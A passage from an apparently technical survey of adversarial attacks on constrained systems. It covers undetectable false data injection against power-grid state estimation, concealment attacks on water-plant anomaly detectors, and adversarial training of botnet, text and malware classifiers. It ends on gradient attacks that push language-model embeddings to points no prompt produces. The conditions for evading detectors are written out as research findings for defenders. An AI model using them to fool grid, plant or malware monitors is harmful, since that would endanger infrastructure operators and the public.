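Changing the threshold can't fix the test, because accurate meters would also read (12, 12, 24) if x were 12. The smaller loan of 9,032 with its instalment of 300 passed the loan equation for the same reason. To catch the false readings, the operator needs other information, such as a meter the attacker can't change or knowledge of which states are likely at that time of day.

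The attack requires knowledge of H and control of the right meters, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are both hard to get. But the attacker may need only a few meters, because each state variable usually affects only a few. In a simulated grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, controlling 10 meters was usually enough to give one state variable a chosen false value. In a longer version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct an undetectable error, whichever meters they are. For this grid, m − n is about 820, far more than an attacker needs if the meters are well chosen.

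Real grids follow nonlinear equations, and the 2011 paper warns that attacks based on the DC model may have limited effect on large grids. However, *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the weakness doesn't depend on the DC approximation. In the nonlinear model, all the readings that error-free meters could produce form a curved surface, and the residual measures the distance from it. False readings that stay on the surface therefore pass. In simulations, Xiao and Weng produced such readings from historical data and the general form of the power equations, without the details of the particular grid. Keeping H secret therefore gives less protection than the original attack suggested.

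### Which meters to protect

Suppose the attacker can't change the first meter. Then the first entry of any error Hc must be zero. That entry is 1 × c, so c must be zero, and no undetectable error is left. Protecting either of the other meters instead has the same effect, since H has no zero entries in this example.

Protecting a meter can mean guarding it or securing its communications, for example with the signatures described earlier. Protection does not stop errors small enough to keep the residual below the threshold, and how large those errors can be depends on which meter is protected. If the protected first meter reads exactly 10 and the attacker controls the other two, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.91 before the residual reaches 1. If the third meter is protected instead, the limit is 0.29, because that meter responds twice as strongly to x.

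With several unknowns, let H_P be the rows of H that belong to the protected meters. An undetectable attack needs a nonzero c with H_P c = 0. No such c exists exactly when H_P has rank n, meaning the protected meters alone determine the whole state. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba and colleagues, 2010) shows that protecting such a set, called a set of basic measurements, is necessary and sufficient to rule out undetectable attacks. The set needs at least n meters, and a second meter that measures the same thing as the first doesn't count toward n. The unprotected meters still help average out random errors.

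In a large grid, n can be several hundred, so an operator may want to protect the most important state variables first. Suppose there are two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and three meters that measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Protecting the first meter secures x₁, but the attacker can still falsify x₂ by raising the other two readings by the same amount. Protecting only the meter for the sum secures neither variable, because the attacker can raise the x₁ reading and lower the x₂ reading by the same amount.

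*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) proves that a group of state variables is safe if and only if the protected meters alone determine their values. This holds if deleting the group's columns from H_P lowers the rank by the number of variables in the group. Finding the smallest set of meters sufficient to protect a group is NP-hard, but the paper's approximate method took seconds on a grid with 300 junctions, where an exact method might take days.

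### Readings that agree too well

Some newer attacks train a neural network on old readings and use it to generate a complete false set. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* that these sets often fit the grid model better than real readings do. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output averages, which removes much of the meters' random noise.

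The researchers therefore flag unusually small residuals as well as unusually large ones. On simulated grids with 14 and 118 junctions, this detected up to 99% of the false readings from three such attacks. The ordinary test detected at most 5% at a similar false-alarm rate.

In the three-meter example with σ = 0.27, real readings give a residual below 0.01 only about 0.07% of the time, so the perfect agreement of (12, 12, 24) would be suspicious. But an attacker can instead add (2, 2, 4) to real readings, which preserves their noise. Readings of (10.1, 9.8, 20.2) become (12.1, 11.8, 24.2), and the residual stays at a normal 0.27. The two-sided test therefore works well against generated readings but does not detect added errors of the form Hc. The study also leaves out attackers who adapt to the new test.

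### Detectors that learn which readings go together

Waterworks and factories often have no precise equivalent of H, but they have records of normal operation on which a detector can be trained. A common type is the *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses the readings into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the readings from that list. Because it is trained on normal data, a large reconstruction error suggests that something is wrong. State estimation similarly reduces m readings to n numbers and predicts the m readings from those. An autoencoder has the same basic weakness, because it passes false readings that it can reconstruct well.

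*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests how many sensors an attacker needs to hide tampering from an autoencoder. The data came from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and a real test facility with 82. In a replay attack, the attacker sends old readings from normal operation. In an optimised attack, the attacker knows the detector and searches for readings that the detector reconstructs well. The table gives recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged.

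| Concealment | Simulated network | Test facility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay of all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Replay of the sensors on one controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Optimised readings for the sensors on one controller | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Changing just 4 of the facility's 82 sensors was enough to bring recall down to 0.12.

Replaying old readings on only some sensors can make an attack easier to detect, since the old readings may contradict the live ones. In one set of tests on the simulated network, partial replays caused more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails with less than 95% of the sensors. But they also found that replaying the sensors on one controller reduced recall on the same network, probably because those sensors depend mostly on each other, so replaying them together creates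 few contradictions.

How hard a system is to fool therefore depends on how many readings the attacker has to change together to keep them consistent, rather than on the total number of sensors. In the three-meter example, the attacker has to change all three, while in the simulated grid, changing 10 of 1,122 was usually enough. A new sensor adds the most protection if its reading depends on quantities that the attacker could otherwise falsify without changing any other part of the system.

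*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks on neural networks trained on labelled examples of normal and false readings. The attacks had to satisfy the linear relations between sensors so that a consistency check would accept them. The attackers in the table had no access to the detector and couldn't see the readings of sensors they didn't control.

| System | Detector's accuracy without this attack | Sensors controlled | False readings detected |
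|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 46 meters | 98.3% | 10 | 14.4% |
| | | 13 | 4.3% |
| | | 15 | 28.1% |
| Water treatment plant | 97.2% | 2 | 1.3% |
| | | 5 | 2.3% |
| | | 7 | 1.1% |

Controlling more sensors didn't always help the attacker. In another test on the water plant, where the attacker could see every reading but had no access to the detector, detection rose from 0% when the attacker controlled two sensors to 89.3% with seven. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls more sensors has to satisfy more relations.

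Controlling more sensors can't always make an attacker do worse, because an attacker with seven sensors can leave five of them alone. If the plant checks every relation, a perfect search with seven sensors would do at least as well as one with two. The worse results with more sensors probably reflect the difficulty of the search, and the false readings to be hidden also differed from case to case. On the grid, the false changes made with 15 meters were about five times as large as those made with 10. A defender shouldn't count on an attacker doing worse with more sensors.

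Li and colleagues also tried an earlier method in which an autoencoder makes the false readings look normal. The grid's neural network detected none of these readings, but more than 90% broke the physical relations, so the residual test would have removed them. Xiao and Weng give a small example of why this happens. Suppose the valid readings are the squares of real numbers, so they are never negative. An encoder that takes the cube root and a decoder that cubes the result reproduce every valid reading exactly. But if an attacker shifts the encoder's output below zero, the decoder produces a negative number, which cannot be a valid reading.

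### Physical formulas written by a language model

Engineers can write down individual physical relations instead of having a model learn them all at once, but they have to do this separately for every plant. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) use a language model to write these relations. The model receives a description of a water network and a year of normal data, and proposes formulas. For example, a pump that is off should have no flow, and a tank's level should change by the inflow minus the outflow. Software fits the unknown constants to the data and reports how often each formula raises a false alarm to the model, which then revises the set. The finished detector has about 20 formulas and runs without the language model.

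The test covered seven attacks on a simulated water network, most of which hid their effects behind false readings. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, the detector flagged 87% of the hours under attack, while the best of six conventional detectors flagged 35%. About one in nine of the hours it flagged was a false alarm, compared with one in ten for the conventional detector. The F1 score fell from 0.88 to about 0.60 when the model had to write the formulas from the description alone, without testing them on data.

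Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the advantage to how little each relation normally varies. Water demand changes a great deal over a day, so a detector that considers all the variation together misses a moderately false pressure reading. But two neighbouring stations on the same pipe should have almost the same pressure, so a false reading from one of them stands out. In one attack, the replayed readings from one station disagreed with the live readings from the station next to it. To hide, an attacker would have to falsify every reading in the violated relation, and then those in any other relation that the new values broke. The experiment didn't test such an attacker, because the attacks were recorded in advance.

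One of the seven attacks got past the formulas almost entirely. It altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the control centre stayed within its normal range. The detector flagged only 19% of that attack, and none of the conventional detectors did much better.

### Detection with few false alarms

*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* reports no false alarms for two detectors in a simulation. The 2025 study set each threshold slightly above the highest value seen in runs without an attack. This guarantees no false alarms on those runs only, and a real plant may exceed the threshold on an unusual day. When Erba and colleagues ran their detector live at the test facility, it raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation. That is nearly 5% of the time, compared with about 1%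 on the recorded data.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to data from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis.

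| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Related sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

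The neural detectors did far worse on the real plant, but the comparison may be somewhat unfair because Blakely never tuned their settings. The real plant also ran almost entirely in a steady state, which suits the classical methods. None of the disturbances adapted to the detectors, so a capable attacker could probably do better than these figures suggest.

The classical detectors caught related sensors that moved together. This is compatible with the result about Hc, because some of these detectors also measure how far the plant is from its usual state, whereas the residual test doesn't account for how likely a state is. These detectors can therefore flag consistent readings if the readings describe an unusual state.

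The zeros for replay are less alarming than they look, because Blakely replaced normal readings with other normal readings and so hid no tampering that the remaining sensors could reveal. The test shows that the detectors can't recognise old data as old, but not that they would miss a replay used to hide a real change in the plant. In some of the tests by Erba and colleagues, partial replays failed to hide such a change.

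Detectors also miss different disturbances depending on what they measure. One of the classical detectors measures how quickly readings change. A constant shift doesn't change the differences between successive readings, so this detector did no better than chance when related sensors shifted together. It measured even less change in a sensor stuck at a false value than in a healthy one. Detectors that compare each reading with its normal value easily caught the stuck sensor, so a plant that can run only a few detectors should choose ones that measure different things.

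## Hardening a model with infeasible examples and added features

An input that passes every integrity check still reaches the model, which has to classify it correctly. *Adversarial training* tries to make the model better at this by training it on attacked examples with their correct labels. PGD makes such examples quickly, but on data with constraints nearly all of them are impossible. Realistic examples can take thousands of times longer to make, so training on impossible ones would save a lot of time if it also protected the model against realistic attacks.

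### The argument for impossible examples

In the standard form, from Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause for one training record, and 𝔼 is the average over all records. Let F be the changes in S that lead to feasible vectors. Since F is a part of S,

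$$\max_{\delta\in F} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

A model that is correct on every vector in a region is also correct on the feasible ones, so the defender doesn't have to know the feasibility constraints.

The inequality is always true, but it covers only the region S, and a realistic attack may leave that region. Take the traffic record (10, 500, 5,000), scaled as in the audit example, and let S move each scaled feature by up to 0.05. The region then covers 5 to 15 connections, averages of 450 to 550 bytes and totals of 2,500 to 7,500. It contains the impossible record (10, 500, 3,000) but not the consistent record (10, 300, 3,000), whose average is too low. If the attacker can't remove connections, every consistent record they can reach inside the region has a total of at least 4,500. Training on this region may therefore do nothing to harden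 the model against this attacker lowering the total to 3,000.

Training also only approximates the inner maximum, using whatever PGD finds in a few steps. On the credit network, PGD fooled the model on 22% of the requests and MoEvA2 on 97%, so a model could learn to handle everything PGD finds and still fail on most requests.

Finally, the model may lose accuracy on real inputs. Suppose it is trained to label (10, 500, 3,000) as malicious, even though nobody can send that record. The consistent record (6, 500, 3,000) differs only by four connections, so the model may now flag it too, which is a false alarm if the record comes from a harmless program.

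### The same test in three domains

Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022) measured how much these gaps matter. For each task, they hardened one model with a fast, unrealistic attack and another with a slow, realistic one, using the same number of examples. They then ran a realistic attack against both models. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
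|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

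**Botnet traffic.** The cheap attack was PGD, and none of its examples satisfied the domain constraints. All the examples from FENCE, which moves related features together, did. PGD training nevertheless gave complete protection against FENCE, even though FENCE ran for 100 steps in the test and PGD for only five in training. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly lower figures, such as a gain of 96 points for PGD.)

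PGD training also reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the AUC (the chance that the model scores a random botnet record higher than a random harmless one) fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE. Training on impossible examples therefore doesn't necessarily lower AUC more than training on possible ones. One reason may be that the researchers stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the model, which kept the changes small.

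There are two reasons for caution. First, a model that flags all traffic also has a robust accuracy of 100%, and AUC can't rule out a shift toward flagging more traffic, because it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. The false-alarm rate at the threshold in use would show whether this happened. Second, FENCE was the only realistic attack tested, so a different search might still have found inputs that evade the PGD-trained model.

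For text, the attack that needs less compute is DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". Training on misspellings helped against synonyms, but much less than training on synonyms did. Training on TextFooler's examples also helped against PWWS, another synonym attack, raising robust accuracy on the film reviews from 12.2% to 27.5%. Training on misspellings raised it to 19.6%.

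The misspelt reviews in this test are often implausible. A proofreading tool filtered out 87% of the successful ones, compared with 7% of the successful examples from TextFooler. But anyone can type a misspelt review, so its feature vector comes from a real input. The text results therefore provide little evidence about vectors that no input can produce.

AIMED edits Windows malware and runs each edited program in an isolated environment to check that it still works. Retraining a random forest on 1,500 malware samples attacked this way raised its robust accuracy by 19 points, while retraining on PGD examples raised it by 0.6 points. Retraining on MoEvA2 examples, which all satisfied the seven known relations between features, slightly lowered robust accuracy, to 75.75%. With those constraints switched off, MoEvA2 gave 75.35%, so enforcing them made practically no difference.

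The comparison between domains is imperfect because the two tests used PGD differently. In the botnet test, PGD made new examples against the current model throughout training. A random forest has no gradient, so for the malware test the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network and added them to the forest's training data once. This procedure may explain some of PGD's failure in the malware test, but MoEvA2, which can attack a forest directly, did no better.

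### Direction and size of the changes

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing where the two kinds of attack move a record. *Cosine similarity* compares directions: it is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. What the researchers call *aggressiveness* compares sizes:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here D is the distance, x is the original record, x̂ is the attacked record, and x^nn is the nearest genuine record that the model correctly puts in the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the attacked record is as far from the original as x^nn is.

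In the scaled traffic example, PGD's change is (0, 0, −0.04), and the change to the consistent record (10, 300, 3,000) is (0, −0.2, −0.04). The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.04}{0.04 \times \sqrt{0.2^2+0.04^2}} \approx 0.20$$

so the two changes have little in common, although both lower the total to 3,000. If the nearest harmless record is 0.25 away, their aggressiveness is 0.16 and 0.82.

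| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Malware differs from the rest in these numbers. AIMED moved programs in another direction and much farther, so the infeasible examples never came near the programs it produced. MoEvA2 altered only features related to byte frequencies, while AIMED also altered hundreds of others, mostly ones that record imported functions.

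AIMED's average of 42 may be misleading. The paper gives a standard deviation of zero for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2. The second figure is impossible, because MoEvA2's average is 0.02 over a few thousand non-negative values. If the two entries are swapped, a few very large changes may account for most of AIMED's average.

Direction and size don't explain why unrealistic examples worked so much better for botnets than for text. The cosine similarity is almost the same for the film reviews as for the Neris botnet data, and the sizes match better for the reviews. The researchers offer two further observations to explain the difference. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so learning not to rely on that feature protects against both. In text, the misspelt examples clustered in a few places, while the synonym examples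 spread out more widely. These explanations are sensible, but with only three domains it's hard to tell whether they would predict the outcome in a fourth.

### More examples and what they cost

Unrealistic examples take less computation to generate, so they would still be useful if a large number of them could replace a few realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the text models for up to 20 rounds instead of five and by raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. Neither change helped. They conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, no amount of computation will make them help.

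A fourfold increase is thin evidence for "no amount", and an Android experiment described below contradicts it. But the savings they hoped for are large:

| Task | Attack | Seconds per example | Relative to the cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | TextFooler | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet | FENCE | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 | 1 |
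| Malware | MoEvA2 | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | 45.3 | 22,650 |

At these speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples takes 3 seconds with PGD, 15 hours with MoEvA2 and 19 hours with AIMED. MoEvA2 was the worst choice for this task because it took nearly as long as building real programs and gave no protection. For text and botnets, realistic examples took less than ten times as long to generate as unrealistic ones, a delay many defenders could accept.

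Constraints don't always make an attack slow. In tests on tabular data, Silva and colleagues found that making the examples respect the properties of the data added little to the total time. Attacks are slow when they need long searches or real objects that somebody has to build and run. Training on directly altered vectors remains in use because it avoids both. For example, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) hardens a detector with a single gradient step per example.

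### Android examples that follow learned dependencies

Training can also use examples that are more realistic than plain PGD's but are not real objects. A later version of the Android study by Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, used feature dependencies learned from real apps to correct PGD's examples during training. For each added feature, the correction also adds every feature that always occurs with it and at least one from the group most closely related to it. If PGD adds the function that sends text messages, for instance, the corrected example also gets the permission to send them.

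The researchers then attacked the hardened detectors with Pierazzi and colleagues' method, which builds real apps. The detectors are neural networks that use different sets of features. The table gives their robust accuracy.

| Detector's features | Added features allowed | Trained on plain PGD examples | Trained on corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30 | 83.4% | 92.7% |
| DroidAPIMiner | 6 | 25.4% | 59.9% |
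| RAMDA | 15 | 53.5% | 73.5% |
| R-PackDroid | 15 | 20.4% | 28.5% |

Without hardening, the DREBIN network had a robust accuracy of 51.6%. Training on plain PGD examples therefore produced most of the improvement on that network, and the corrections added nine points. The corrections made a much bigger difference on DroidAPIMiner. Accuracy on unaltered apps always stayed within half a point of the undefended detectors, although training on corrected examples lowered the share of unaltered malware detected by up to 2.4 points.

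A corrected vector may still be unrealisable, and the learned dependencies are only approximate. In the real apps that the attack built, an average of 74% of the added features satisfied these dependencies, compared with 45% for PGD. Examples can apparently be useful for training even if they aren't exactly right.

The detectors also performed worse on newer apps. On apps released between 2020 and 2022, the DREBIN network trained on corrected examples had a robust accuracy of 80.2%, still the best of the methods tested. But its accuracy on unaltered apps was 85.2%, compared with 89.1% for the undefended network. The two networks had been almost equally accurate on unaltered apps in the older test set, so a defender who tested only on that set would have missed the difference.

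In another experiment, Bostani and colleagues compared examples made in feature space with real modified apps. They retrained a linear DREBIN detector and attacked it twice. In one attack, the attacker could insert only the pieces of code that the researchers had used to make the real training apps. In the other, the attacker could also insert other pieces.

| Training examples | Retraining time | Robust accuracy, same pieces of code | Robust accuracy, all pieces |
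|---|---|---|---|
| 500 real modified apps | 31 hours | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| 500 vectors, no dependencies | 3 minutes | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| 500 vectors with dependencies | 4 minutes | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| About 10,000 vectors, no dependencies | 16 minutes | 85.4% | 37.4% |
| About 10,000 vectors with dependencies | 26 minutes | 100% | 82.9% |

Training on the real apps gave the worst protection once the attacker had new code pieces to use. The apps covered only the changes that a small set of code pieces could make, and the detector learned to recognise those pieces. Realistic examples are therefore not enough if they lack variety.

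The paper's headline improvement of 77.9 points is the difference between 82.9% with about 10,000 vectors and 5.0% with 500 apps. With 500 examples each, the difference is 15.8 points. The larger figure still matters to a defender with limited time, because even the 10,000 vectors took less than half an hour.

Increasing the number of unconstrained vectors from 500 to about 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 14.8% to 37.4%, so more unrealistic examples can help. These vectors probably resembled the real attack more than PGD's malware vectors resembled AIMED's programs, because the method that made them works much like the real attack but operates on vectors. The result fits the explanation based on direction better than the rule that more examples never help.

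### Protection against one attack may not extend to another

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) shows how specific the protection can be. The study used a detector that turns Windows programs into images and retrains every month. One attack, PGD, changed the pixels directly. Another, MalGuise, rewrote the programs while keeping them working. Against the undefended detector, PGD always succeeded and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

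PGD training cut PGD's success rate to as low as 3.2%. But at false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, MalGuise's success rate against nearly all the PGD-trained detectors was about the same as against the undefended one, or higher. Training on programs altered by MalGuise cut MalGuise's success rate to 5.1%, but PGD still succeeded every time.

That last result may matter less than it seems. PGD changes pixels all over the image, and a program with bytes changed all over probably wouldn't run. A defender who worries about working malware should prefer the MalGuise-trained detector, even though it seems to offer no protection against PGD. The training was also practical when the researchers attacked only the recent malware in the training data. The monthly update took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24, and the detection rate on unaltered malware fell by at most four points. Attacking the older malware as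 well reduced MalGuise's success rate to 3.2%, but the update then took 18.4 hours and the detection rate fell by 32 to 44 points.

Training on realistic examples may also give less protection if the search that produced them was too weak. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to choose which pieces of benign code to insert into Android malware. They compared it with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, giving both the same pieces so that only the strategy differed. Both attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against detectors trained on the new attack. Detectors trained on the older attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection shrank when the attacker gained pieces that the defender hadn't used in training, much as in the experiment with the linear DREBIN detector.

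Simonetto and colleagues also found that retraining the credit network on a stronger attack's examples protected it more. Retraining on examples from C-PGD, their weak gradient attack, lowered MoEvA2's success rate only from 97.5% to 94.9%. Retraining on MoEvA2's own examples, made from the same original requests, lowered it to 85.2%. On the botnet network, retraining on MoEvA2's examples cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. All these examples were feasible, so the difference on the credit network comes from how well each attack searched.

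### Adding features that must stay consistent

Simonetto and colleagues also propose a defence that needs no attacked examples. It adds new features, and with them new constraints that an attack has to satisfy. Each new feature combines two old ones:

$$f_e(x) = (\bar{f}_1 \le x_1)\;\oplus\;(\bar{f}_2 \le x_2)$$

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values of the two old features, and the bars mark their averages in the training data. ⊕ is the *exclusive or*, which gives 1 if exactly one of the two comparisons is true and 0 otherwise.

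Suppose the average loan is 12,000 and the average yearly income is 60,000. An applicant who asks for 10,000 and earns 50,000 is below both averages, so the new feature is 0. If an attack raises the income to 65,000, exactly one value is above average, so the new feature must change to 1. A vector that keeps the feature at 0 breaks the new constraint.

The researchers add such features for pairs of the most important mutable features, and add fewer than a quarter as many as there are original features. With 47 credit features, this limit allows one new feature for each of the ten pairs among the top five. They train the model on the longer vectors and assume that the attacker knows the new features and their formulas. The table gives MoEvA2's success rate.

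| Model | No defence | Retraining on MoEvA2's examples | Added features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, network | 97.48% | 85.20% | 80.43% | 77.43% |
| Botnet, network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | – |
| Credit, forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| Botnet, forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware, forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Web addresses, forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

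For the combined defence on the credit network, the researchers used more retraining examples. Retraining alone with that many examples gave 82.00%. The increase on the botnet forest is about five of 389 records and may be chance. In every other case, the added features seem to help, sometimes more than retraining does.

However, the new features are computed from the old ones, so they don't rule out any real object. If g computes all the new features, each old vector x becomes (x, g(x)), and the feasible vectors correspond one to one with those from before. An applicant can still submit the same loan applications. Because the system computes the new features itself, an attacker who changes real objects automatically satisfies the new constraints.

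Suppose a model receives the new features but its output doesn't depend on them, so it makes the same mistakes on the same applications as the old model. MoEvA2, as described, would still have to find consistent values for the new features, and its success rate would probably fall. The defence would look effective even though it gave no protection.

The added features make an attacker search considerably more. With ten pairs among five features, each feature belongs to four pairs. If an attack moves one of the five across its average, the four added features that depend on it have to flip at the same time, and the vector is penalized until they do. Gradients don't help, because the exclusive or jumps between 0 and 1, and the success rate of C-PGD, a gradient-based attack, fell from 9.85% to zero on the credit network. MoEvA2 reached 84% success against the undefended credit network after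 12 generations, but needed about 100 to reach the same rate against the defended ones.

An attacker can avoid this search by changing only the original features and recomputing g after every step, as other attacks recompute the instalment of a loan, so that the new constraints always hold. Running MoEvA2 this way would show how much of the defence remains. Any remaining defence would be a real gain, which is possible because the added features also change what the model learns during training. Such a gain could explain part of the drop on the credit forest, from 41.5% to 19.7%, but the published results can't separate it from the effect of the added constraints.

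A quicker test reuses the vectors that fooled the old model. The tester computes the new features for each vector and runs the extended vectors through the new model. If most of them still fool it, MoEvA2 has simply failed to find them again. MoEvA2 also isn't the strongest available attack, since CaFA found more feasible adversarial examples in tests by Ben-Tov and colleagues.

Features can offer firmer protection if the designer chooses them with the attacker's edits in mind. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for solving the problem in the feature map, together with a *monotonic* detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If every edit available to the attacker either raises features or leaves them unchanged, no edit can lower the score. The guarantee fails if the attacker finds an edit that lowers a feature.

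### Choosing examples and testing the result

A defender who has to decide what to train on can proceed as follows.

1. **Build a few hundred realistic attacks first.** Use objects where possible, and otherwise the best constrained search available. Set aside one kind of edit, such as some of the code pieces, and don't use it in training.

2. **Compare the cheap examples with the realistic ones.** Check the direction and size of the changes and which features change most. If they differ as much as PGD and AIMED did on malware, cheap examples are unlikely to help. If they are similar, a trial is worthwhile.

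3. **Run a small trial with equal numbers.** Train one model on cheap examples, one on feasible examples and one on realistic examples, and retrain a fourth without any attacked examples as a control. Then repeat the trial with several times as many cheap examples, since they cost so little. If the cheap examples come close to the realistic ones, use them. If they help only partly, a mixture may work better than either kind alone, though this needs its own trial.

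4. **Attack each hardened model afresh.** Old adversarial examples show only that the model has learned those examples. The new attack should be stronger than the one used in training. Simonetto and colleagues gave the attacker four times the distance limit of the defence. Li and colleagues used 20 PGD steps in the test and five in training, and also tried a larger limit. Under that larger limit, PGD fooled one model every time, although the model had resisted most attacks at the limit it was trained for.

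5. **Change the method as well as the budget.** Include a search that played no part in training and the edits set aside in step 1. For added features, recompute them after every change. Keep raising the budget until the success rate stops rising.

6. **Attack the same objects for every model.** A hardened model may miss malware that the old one caught, and those samples then drop out of its success rate. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only malware that all their models had detected. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the harder samples, so the detection rate on all unaltered malware has to appear next to it, at a fixed false-alarm rate and preferably on recent data.

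7. **Report vector attacks and object attacks separately.** The benchmark in *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, has one track for altered feature vectors and another for modified apps. With 200 attacked objects, a robust accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so a smaller difference between two models isn't a good reason to choose the more expensive one.

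## Embeddings and activations that no prompt produces

Impossible feature vectors can also occur in language models, which take text prompts as input but compute with long lists of numbers. Researchers often change those numbers directly because finding a prompt that would have the same effect takes much longer. The result may be a list that no prompt can produce.

### From text to activations

A *tokeniser* splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The model looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A series of layers then processes the embeddings, and each layer outputs a new list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every position. In the models discussed here, the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next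 token from the final layer's activation at the last position.

A model accepts at most some number K of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. For a vocabulary V, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives it as

$$|S| = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |V|^k$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3 + 9 = 12 prompts of at most K = 2 tokens. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of exactly ten tokens. But each prompt produces only one activation at a given layer and position, while the next layer could process any activation in a continuous space. The activations that prompts produce are isolated points in that space and have no volume. They are the image of the feature map φ, which here consists of the tokeniser and the layers up to the given one.

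The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points. A vector halfway between the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" normally matches no token, and an attack that follows a gradient through embedding space will almost always end at a vector that matches no token either.

A prompt can't produce every sequence of real tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "revolution" as well as the pieces "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The tokeniser always turns the typed word into the single token, its *canonical* tokenisation, and never into the four pieces.

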